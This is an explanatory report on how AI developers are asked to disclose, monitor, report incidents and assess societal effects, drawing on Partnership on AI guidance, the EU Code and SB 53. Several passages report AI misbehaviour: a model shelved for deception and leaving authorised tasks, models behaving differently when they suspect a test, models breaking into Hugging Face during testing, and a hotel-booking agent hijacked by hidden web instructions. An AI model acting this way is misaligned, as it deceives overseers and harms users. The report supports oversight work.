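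The baseline also covers benchmark scores, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, risks and limitations, gaps in testing, and effects on workers and the environment.

Outsiders can use these details to check a provider's claims. The amount of computing power used in training gives a rough idea of how much energy it took. Information about the training data may help a researcher judge whether the model did well on a benchmark because the data included the questions.

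However, Partnership on AI says only that the list "can" include these items, so a provider could publish very little and still claim to have met the baseline. A provider may also withhold ingredients if sharing them carries a sufficient risk of harm. This exception doesn't mention trade secrets, but a company can protect those by leaving them off the list. It has less excuse for omitting a bad test result, because the baseline includes results, limitations and the steps taken to reduce risk, and makes no exception for embarrassing findings.

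### Documentation for downstream developers

Under guideline 10, the provider writes instructions for companies that will build on its model. These cover at least appropriate uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk and safe development practices. For example, a recruitment firm building a CV screener would want to know whether the model tends to associate engineering with men, and how to test the finished product for that bias. The provider should therefore warn clearly about any fault it cannot fully fix, since the firm may be able to correct for it or choose another model.

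Partnership on AI recommends asking developers what they need, such as safety checklists or a place to send questions. Under the Transparency chapter of the EU Code (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping model documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. This commitment applies to many models besides the most advanced ones.

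### Safeguards against unsafe use

Under Guideline 11, the provider should restrict what people can do with the model. It should build safety features into the model and its interface, and publish terms of use that explain how it will enforce them. It should also check users' identity or eligibility, filter content, limit how fast users can send requests, and keep testing whether jailbreaks get past these controls.

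Several safeguards work better than one because they stop different people. Terms of use deter people who want to keep their accounts, but determined attackers will ignore them and try to get past the model's filters. If tests show that a model can write working cyberattacks, its developer might let verified security firms use that ability and have the model refuse such requests from everyone else. If the refusals are easy to get around, the developer needs to improve the safeguards or give fewer people access to the model.

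### How OpenAI responded to two bad results

OpenAI found serious problems in two models in 2026 and responded differently to each. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

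OpenAI then decided that the model had reached the critical threshold, meaning it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. It still released the model, with restrictions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities.

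OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what its developers intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

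OpenAI may have had a good reason to treat the two results differently. Controlling access can keep a dangerous ability away from most users, but it does much less to protect the people who are allowed to use a model from being deceived by it.

The shelving is good evidence that an internal test can stop a commercial release. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier models barely passed. The commercial cost was probably limited, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

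### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) contains something like the safety case that Partnership on AI recommends preparing during development. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

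Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the argument for safety will weaken as models become more capable, even if nothing else changes.

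The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. It appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date that *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for the report's coverage, 15 July. By then, a bad verdict could have influenced later models but not the original decisions about the models in the report, so the review was not a pre-release test.

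Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with the EU Code, which requires that evaluators keep control over publishing their findings when signatories attach outside reports to a Model Report.

METR had better terms for a second review in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw extensive non-public data beyond the report. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to a finding. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

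### When a model suspects a test

Evaluators usually assume that a model behaves in a test much as it will after release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the technical report behind this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

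A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, so the 96% figure is not a rate of deception. Anthropic's own tests come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found strong enough signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed, so nobody can correct the test scores for it.

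A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, evaluators whose tests are obvious to the model could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

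AISI's finding probably means that good alignment scores deserve less weight. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and measure what happens when a model thinks it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also recommends keeping chains of thought readable, because much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading them. A company that trained its model not to mention tests might get a much lower figure than 96%, even if the model was just as suspicious that it was being tested.

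### Disclosure against security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some of their evidence private. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help someone build one. A description of a weakness in a company's monitoring could help an attacker, or perhaps a future model, evade detection. Competitors could benefit from details of architecture and training methods.

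Developers usually disclose more to regulators and outside reviewers than to the public. Signatories to the EU code of practice give the AI Office a Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and can remove sensitive commercial and security information from the public summary. Anthropic has given METR unredacted drafts since at least METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR said the report noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

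Publishing a redacted report works only if readers can trust the reviewers who see the full version. Jurkovic and colleagues found that examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could correct the overly optimistic impression the public version gave, which is a good argument for letting reviewers say when a redaction matters.

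Cotra wants to go further and make the evidence itself public. She argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't inspect. Her argument is strongest for evidence that would be of little use to an attacker, which seems to include the pass marks for most evaluations and how Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. Her argument is weaker for working attacks or instructions for making a pathogen, which a small group of reviewers can check without publishing.

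### Thorough testing against release schedules

Testing takes time and computing power that a company could use for its next model. Evaluators are also scarce. If five companies each released four major models a year, and an outside team needed four weeks to test each one, the work would take 80 weeks, more than one team could finish in a 52-week year.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests for longer than its rivals may lose customers and investors to them. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies could end up on different release timelines just as both prepared to go public.

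One reply is that evaluators can start earlier, preparing on smaller versions or previous models so that less work remains at the end. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, covering training as well as finished models. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for this. Working alongside company employees could also make evaluators less independent, so they would need secure funding and a right to publish.

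Companies can also release in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, and collect more evidence before they widen access. Staged release helps less against harms that a few early users could cause, or that could occur inside the company before release. OpenAI had to pause some training for two weeks after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

A common minimum testing period would reduce the competitive disadvantage of delaying a release, because every company would have to wait. The EU Code's 20 business days come closest, although the European Commission gives that figure as an example of an appropriate period, not a fixed rule. Waiting also delays security teams that could use a model to repair their systems. But GPT-6 Astra debuted 27 days after OpenAI announced that it was slowing the model, which is about as long as 20 business days. A leading company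 can apparently accept a wait of that length, at least when it thinks the risk is serious enough.

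## What are developers asked to do after release?

Under the PAI Guidance, a provider that has released a model should monitor it (guideline 12), report incidents (13), set criteria for withdrawing it (14) and help develop a shared standard for public reports (15). Partnership on AI leaves most of the details to providers. The EU Code and California's SB 53 are more specific about what a provider must report and how quickly.

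### What a provider can and cannot see

As a baseline, providers are asked to keep checking the model's performance and fairness, and to look for misuse, unintended uses and risks that arise when someone combines it with other models. They also need a process for responding to problems, which includes telling partners about significant incidents. Recommended practices beyond this baseline include explaining to the public how the monitoring works and studying the model's real-world effects with outside researchers.

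How much a provider can monitor depends on where the model runs. Suppose the company whose model finds software flaws offers it through its own chat website. The company can see every prompt and answer, and which account sent each request. If 40 new accounts all start asking about the same brand of router, it can block them that afternoon. If a security firm builds a product on the model through the company's programming interface, the company still sees the product's requests but may not know who the firm's customers are. If the company publishes the weights and the firm runs the model on its own computers, the company can't see the requests and learns how the model is used only if someone tells it.

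*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the Partnership on AI, contrasts OpenAI's GPT-4, which the company served through its own interface, with Meta's Llama 3, which anyone could download. For a downloadable model, more of the responsibility falls on application developers and hosting services.

Even complete logs don't record what happens after the conversation. A provider could check whether a recruitment firm's CV screener gives men and women different scores, but it wouldn't know whom the firm interviewed or hired. The firm has that data but may be unable to share it for privacy reasons. A provider therefore can't do all of the baseline's fairness monitoring by itself.

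Signatories of the EU Code also look beyond their own logs. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, lists examples such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the released model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. There is an exception for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed. Still, this promise is much firmer than anything in guideline 12, and it lets outsiders test models that no outsider tested before release.

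### How Clio analyses conversations in bulk

People send AI assistants millions of messages a day. Staff cannot read them all, and most users would not want them to. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in conversations without anyone reading them. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it, the tool works roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private details.
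2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
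6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with writing a dark comedy.

If 3,000 people asked for help with a broken payment page, an analyst might see a group called "debug online checkout code" and its size, but none of the conversations.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio identified the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each, so a large provider can't easily claim that finding out how people use its model is too expensive.

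The privacy protections are a series of filters. They don't provide a mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to give for a tool that produces free text. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could get private facts past all the filters. They tested this on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations. Anthropic thinks an outsider could in principle manipulate the live system, but that the difficulty would be far out of proportion to the reward (*Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). That may be true today, but it is a weaker assurance than saying the filters would stop an attack.

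For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio without the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This is how it found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated before removing the accounts, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other filters, and found that they wrongly flagged requests for CV advice and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

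Clio is poor at finding rare events. If one conversation in 100,000 involved planning a serious attack, a sample of 250,000 would contain two or three, probably too few to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse. If a model can write cyberattacks, one such case could matter more than the rest of the sample, so the provider would also need filters that check each request as it arrives.

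### Letting outsiders study the data

In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR choose what to study in its usage data, a choice that providers make themselves when they analyse their own data. Each team designed a study of about 250,000 conversations using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only the grouped results. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company could review the findings only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. The Stanford team found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

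Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly because they described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which ones and why. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

The researchers' bigger problem was that they couldn't compare the groups with the original conversations. If a question assumes that every conversation contains a fault, the model will find one in each. In Anthropic's example, a model asked about each user's attitude to running might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. One badly worded question in the Oxford study produced results so misleading that Anthropic withheld them all. The Stanford figure could also depend on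 how the team defined "consequential", so it is better read as an estimate than as a count.

The pilot also excluded business accounts and companies that use Claude through its API, so it can provide little evidence about the recruitment firms and banks whose products affect people who never chose to use the model.

### Monitoring that leads to a ban

In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it traced to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says the accounts were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and is based in Israel. Outsiders can look up what the institute publishes, but they have to trust OpenAI about the Russian link because they cannot inspect the account records behind it.

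Readers can check some of the claims in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). It includes a photograph of a data centre and an edited version that a probably fake account posted on X, so readers could look for the post and confirm that someone had altered the picture. But they could not confirm that the operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, because that evidence is in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI could let an outside reviewer see the logs in confidence, much as METR has seen unredacted risk reports. That would help readers judge whether OpenAI had identified the right people.

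A ban may also achieve less than it seems to, because the people behind such campaigns may use different AI models for different parts of the work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same person had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of influence operations. Those reports showed OpenAI part of the work, most of which was happening elsewhere. Another provider might have had other evidence, which is a good reason for companies to share what they find.

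### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human or other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An incident is serious if it kills someone or seriously harms their health, disrupts critical infrastructure seriously and irreversibly, or causes one of the other harms to a serious degree. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard.

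If a customer discovers and reports that the company's model will write a working attack on hospital software, that is a hazard. If a criminal uses the attack to steal patients' addresses, it becomes an incident. If the attack shuts down an intensive care unit and a patient dies, it is a serious incident, even though the model was only an indirect cause.

Under guideline 13, the provider should give outsiders and its own staff ways to report incidents and concerns, with a secure channel for outsiders, and notify regulators and partners of critical incidents "according to established criteria". Partnership on AI doesn't supply the criteria, and notes that baseline practices are still emerging. It also recommends contributing anonymised data to shared incident collections. One such collection is the AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped to found.

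### Who must be told, and by when

The EU Code and SB 53 do have criteria. The California deadlines below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute.

| Rule | Event | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and any relevant national authority | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
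| EU Code | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
| EU Code | Incident not yet resolved | Same | Update at least every four weeks |
| EU Code | Incident resolved | Same | Final report within 60 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
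| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

The first EU report on a serious incident can be incomplete. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. A full analysis of the cause can follow later. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

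California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the EU Code does. A signatory of the Code has five days to report the theft of a model's weights, but under SB 53 the theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. A developer in California would probably not have to report a criminal's use of its model in a cyberattack on a hospital that caused one death, either. For cyberattacks, the law is concerned with models acting without meaningful human oversight, and with risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even if nobody is hurt, however, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

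The EU deadlines start when the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, and California's start when the developer discovers the incident. A provider that monitors badly could therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet every deadline. The EU Code partly addresses this by having signatories check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell downstream companies how to report problems.

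Those companies may have deadlines of their own. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, also with a general limit of 15 days. A fault in a CV screener could lead to one report from the firm that sells it and another from the provider of the underlying model.

Very little of this reporting is public. California accepts reports through a confidential portal and exempts them from its public records law. Its first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), so the public has no official count yet.

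### Restricting, suspending and retiring a model

Guideline 14 distinguishes three ways to withdraw a model. The provider should decide in advance what would trigger each, but Partnership on AI does not suggest any triggers. For the company in the example, a sensible policy might be:

- **Restrict** the model to fewer uses when the harm comes from a use that the company can isolate. If customers start attacking other people's systems, it could limit the model's hacking abilities to verified security firms.
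- **Suspend** all use temporarily when the company cannot tell which uses are safe but expects to fix the problem. A newly discovered backdoor would be a good reason.
- **Retire** the model permanently when repairs have failed, or when a safer model can do the same work.

The EU Code is more definite about when developers must act. Signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, when they judge that its risks are no longer acceptable or soon won't be. They judge the risks by the tiers they set during development, so a signatory with lax tiers may still act late.

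Suspension is the hardest of the three to use because every product built on the model stops working at once, so a provider may put off the decision. The provider could make suspension easier by keeping an older model ready to take over and by telling customers in advance how much notice they will get, but the baseline includes neither precaution.

Partnership on AI recommends watching retired models for security problems and continuing effects, since a stolen copy still works after the official service has closed. Under the EU Code, monitoring ends when the provider takes the model off the market, but the weights need protection until the provider publishes or securely deletes them.

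### Four kinds of documentation

A provider can meet the baseline of guideline 15 without publishing any reports. Pratt and Tanjaya spelled out what providers could document while they work on a shared standard, drawing on working groups and a workshop. They describe four practices:

- **Usage:** where people use the model, in which industries and for what, including high-risk uses. Providers can also survey users or share activity logs with trusted researchers.
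- **Research on societal impact:** measures of the effects on jobs, the environment and synthetic media, with data, model access or funding for outside researchers.
- **Incidents and policy violations:** what went wrong, how often users broke the rules, and what the provider did about it.
- **User feedback:** how people can complain, what they complain about, and how the provider follows it up.

The practices are most useful together. If a provider revealed that it had banned 10,000 accounts for fraud, readers couldn't tell whether fraud was common without knowing how many accounts the provider had. They would also need to know how many users had appealed and won to tell whether the bans were fair.

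Providers already collect some of this information but generally do not publish it, and Pratt and Tanjaya identify five obstacles. There are no agreed standards for what to record or who should record it, which leads to what they call "finger-pointing". Privacy rules and contracts stop companies from sharing data with each other. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets or attract lawsuits and regulators. There is little shared infrastructure, such as common databases, to receive the information. When anyone can download a model, its users are scattered among organisations that may have no contact with the provider.

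The incentives are probably the hardest of these problems to fix voluntarily. A provider that publishes 200 incidents looks worse than a rival that searched less carefully and found 20. The EU Code makes reporting a little less risky by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but companies would have a stronger reason to report if their competitors had to do the same.

Pratt and Tanjaya therefore proposed that policymakers commit money to monitoring by September 2025, plan national systems for tracking incidents by March 2026, and extend those systems to the usage of the most capable models by March 2027. The EU form and the California portal partly achieve the second step. There has been less progress on the third. Signatories of the EU Code describe to the AI Office how people have used a model, but these descriptions fall well short of regular, public usage statistics.

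### Agents that act through a user's accounts

A personal agent is an AI system that can use someone's email, calendar or payment accounts on their behalf. In *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI wrote that the ability to understand agents' impacts "remains limited", and named this one of its priorities for 2025.

Slow monitoring is much less useful for agents than for chatbots. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but when an agent sends an email or pays a bill, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the log. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. It then used Clio to analyze a large sample of conversations, and the results helped it improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. Such analysis can reveal problems nobody predicted, but usually only after some users have encountered them.

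Real-time failure detection means checking an agent's actions as it works and stopping it when something looks wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and a web page contains hidden instructions to forward her bank statements to a stranger. A monitor could flag this action as unrelated to the booking and require her approval before the agent continues.

It is hard to decide how often to interrupt the user. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them, the user gets two needless questions a day. If it wrongly stops 10%, she gets 20 and may start approving everything without reading it. It makes sense to save the strictest checks for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as sending money, and to let the agent draft an email without asking.

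Investigators also need good records when detection fails. To learn why the agent forwarded the statements, they would need the user's request, the web page, the agent's reasoning and the email itself. The model provider may have the reasoning, while the application developer has the list of tools the agent used. The email company sees only a message from the user's account, which looks exactly like one she sent herself. If nobody can combine these records, a signatory of the EU Code would struggle to complete the analysis of causes in its incident report. According to the Code's introduction, such information is often scattered, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of an incident.

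Agents could identify themselves to the services they use, so that an email company, for example, can tell the agent's messages from the user's. The EU Code's examples of safeguards for agents include model identification and incident monitoring tools. However, a complete log of a personal agent's work would also record its user's private life. Providers could keep the detailed log on the user's device and request it only after an incident, but they would then find it harder to notice the same failure happening to many people at once.

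## What are developers asked to do about a model's effects on society?

The seven societal guidelines (16 to 22) mostly concern people who never deal with the provider directly, such as workers who label its data or job applicants rejected by a CV screener. Partnership on AI mainly asks providers to measure their models' effects on society and tell people about them. None of the minimums specifies a number, and the closest any comes is the local living wage for data workers.

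### Inspecting models and training data

Under guideline 16, the provider should be open enough about its models and datasets for academics and civil society groups to assess them independently. It should also work with outsiders on ways to audit particular uses, such as hiring. Guideline 16 is broader than guideline 7, which covers testers to whom the provider gives access before release. Under guideline 16, the assessors may be people the provider would not have chosen, and they also examine the training data.

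Some faults are hard to explain without the training data. Suppose a researcher tests a CV screener and finds that it gives women lower scores for engineering jobs. To learn whether the bias came from the foundation model's training text, she would need to search that text. The provider may be unable to publish the text, since it could contain personal information or copyrighted books, but could still let her run searches and see the counts. Partnership on AI doesn't suggest a particular form of access, so providers have to decide what "sufficient transparency" means.

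### Pay and conditions for data workers

Guideline 17 has four minimums for data enrichment work. The provider, or the vendor it hires, should:

- pay workers above their local living wage
- give them clear instructions, and test that they are clear
- let workers opt out of tasks
- give them a simple way to report problems, ask questions and comment on the task

The first two are connected when a vendor pays by the item. Suppose the living wage is $5 an hour and a vendor pays 10 cents for each labelled image. A worker who labels 60 images an hour earns $6. If confusing instructions slow her down to 40, she earns $4 at the same rate. An auditor would therefore need to see her hours as well as her pay.

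Good pay also doesn't prevent some harms. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) gives a scenario in which a company buys images to train a system for detecting skin cancer. The supplier's workers label thousands of images, some of them graphic, and many report that the work has damaged their mental health, but the supplier offers no support. Under guideline 17 they could opt out of the worst tasks, but this does little for workers who lose income each time they opt out. Partnership on AI doesn't include paid alternatives or psychological support in the baseline.

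As additional steps, Partnership on AI recommends running a pilot before a large project, surveying all workers, disclosing new kinds of labour, and extending the same protections to the people who do it. Red teamers are a sensible example because someone who spends all day getting a model to produce violent text may face much the same strain as someone who labels it.

### Human rights due diligence

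The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, describe how a company should find and deal with the harm it does to people's rights. This process is called human rights due diligence. The OECD summarises its four parts, which a provider whose model recruitment firms use might carry out as follows:

1. **Assess actual and potential impacts.** The provider asks whose rights the model could harm, and finds that it may discriminate against women who apply for engineering jobs.
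2. **Act on the findings.** It tries to reduce the bias, and tells recruitment firms how to test for what remains.
3. **Track the response.** It checks with some of those firms whether the gap in scores has narrowed.
4. **Communicate.** It explains what it found and what it did.

Human rights due diligence differs from ordinary risk management mainly in that it looks at risks to people rather than to the company. A company's usual list of risks might include a discrimination lawsuit but leave out the lost job offers if nobody seems likely to sue, while human rights due diligence counts the lost offers themselves as a risk.

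Under the baseline of guideline 18, providers should have a process for assessing human rights impacts before deployment, assess and address the effects on vulnerable communities, and keep improving with feedback from those communities. They should also align their work with guidance such as the UN principles. This is inconsistent because communication is part of due diligence under those principles, but Partnership on AI only recommends that providers publish the risks they identify. A provider that kept its assessment secret could claim to meet the rest of the baseline, but would struggle to argue that it had followed the UN principles.

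### What the OECD's 2026 guidance adds

According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published its guidance on 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and covers companies that supply data, money or computing, companies that build and run AI systems, and companies that use them. Four of its six steps resemble the UN sequence. The OECD adds a first step, building responsible conduct into company policy, and a last one, remedy for people who have suffered harm. The UN principles also cover remedy, but guideline 18 doesn't mention it.

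How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. The OECD illustrates this with scenarios:

| Involvement | Scenario | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A developer trains a model on users' private data without properly telling them, and the model leaks the data | Stop, and remedy the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | A developer sells a tool for monitoring workers to a firm with a record of union busting, which uses it to decide whom to dismiss | Stop contributing, remedy its share, and press the customer to change |
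| It is directly linked to the harm | A developer buys images from a supplier whose labelling work damages workers' mental health | Press the supplier to change |

A provider whose model ends up in a biased CV screener could belong in either of the last two rows. If it warned the recruitment firm about the bias and explained how to test for it, it is probably only linked to the harm. If it knew about the bias, advertised the model for hiring and gave no warning, it probably contributed, and would owe the rejected applicants part of the remedy. A developer that keeps buying from the harmful image supplier and does nothing about the harm may move over time from the third row to the second.

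The OECD also addresses a problem specific to general-purpose models. A provider may have thousands of business customers and can't investigate them all, so it should start with the most significant risks, judged by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how reversible it is, and how likely it is. A provider would therefore look at hiring and policing before help with wedding speeches. If a customer causes harm after the sale, the provider can put pressure on it by withholding updates or support, or by no longer running the servers the product needs.

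Trade unions and campaign groups wanted the OECD's guidance to address specific risks. The OECD takes what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach, so companies choose their own priorities. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, had expected concrete actions on risks to workers. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, it calls the result "little more than a collection of broadly available information" and objects that the guidance leaves out collective bargaining. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, is more positive in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It regrets that the guidance does not name specific human and environmental risks, but thinks the six steps cover matters that many parallel laws and standards miss. It recommends that civil society groups use the guidance in complaints and policy advice.

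TUAC's criticism seems fair with regard to checking, because a union can't easily show that a company ignored a risk if nobody wrote down that the company should look for it. However, the sorting by involvement improves on guideline 18, under which a provider learns that it should assess impacts but not what duties it has or to whom.

The bigger weakness may be that companies don't sign up to the UN principles. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), an account of its forum in Geneva, says the principles still hold up well. But it identifies a gap in remedy, because many companies have not formally committed to them and enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have.

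### Who can complain

Under guideline 19, developers should at least provide a clear feedback channel for application developers, consumers and other direct users. This minimum doesn't cover people who are affected by a model but don't use it. For example, a job applicant rejected by a CV screener may not know that the firm used AI, let alone whose model it was. Gathering the views of such people is only a recommended practice.

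The baseline doesn't require a process for reviewing feedback and using it in decisions, so a provider could meet it by setting up an email address, even if nobody reads the messages. The OECD goes further, saying that engagement should be two-way and that people should have a chance to comment before a company makes a major decision that may affect them. It accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems can't do this for each one and may have to reserve detailed consultation for high-risk uses.

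### How to build an environmental figure

Guideline 20 tells providers to measure and report environmental impacts but not what to include. Google's figures for its Gemini assistant show how much this matters. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, reported that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, less than a television uses in nine seconds. They added up four parts:

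| Part | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle for busy periods or failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.24** |

Many earlier studies measured only the energy used by the chips, often when they were fully occupied. Elsworth and colleagues tried a similar method, counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres, and got 0.10 Wh, less than half their other figure for the same prompt. A provider could meet the baseline by reporting either number.

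Turning electricity into carbon emissions involves another choice. The calculation is:

emissions per prompt = energy × emissions per unit of electricity + a share of the emissions from the hardware

Google used 94 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh). This is a "market-based" figure, which gives a company credit for the clean energy it buys. The "location-based" figure, for the grids where the data centres actually are, was 345 grams. Outside researchers chose a third value for Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which by default assumes that a data centre burns gas on site, at 640 grams. Applied to Google's 0.24 Wh, with its hardware share of 0.01 grams, these give:

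| Source of electricity | Grams per kWh | Grams per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Google's supply, after credit for clean energy | 94 | 0.03 |
| Google's local grids | 345 | 0.09 |
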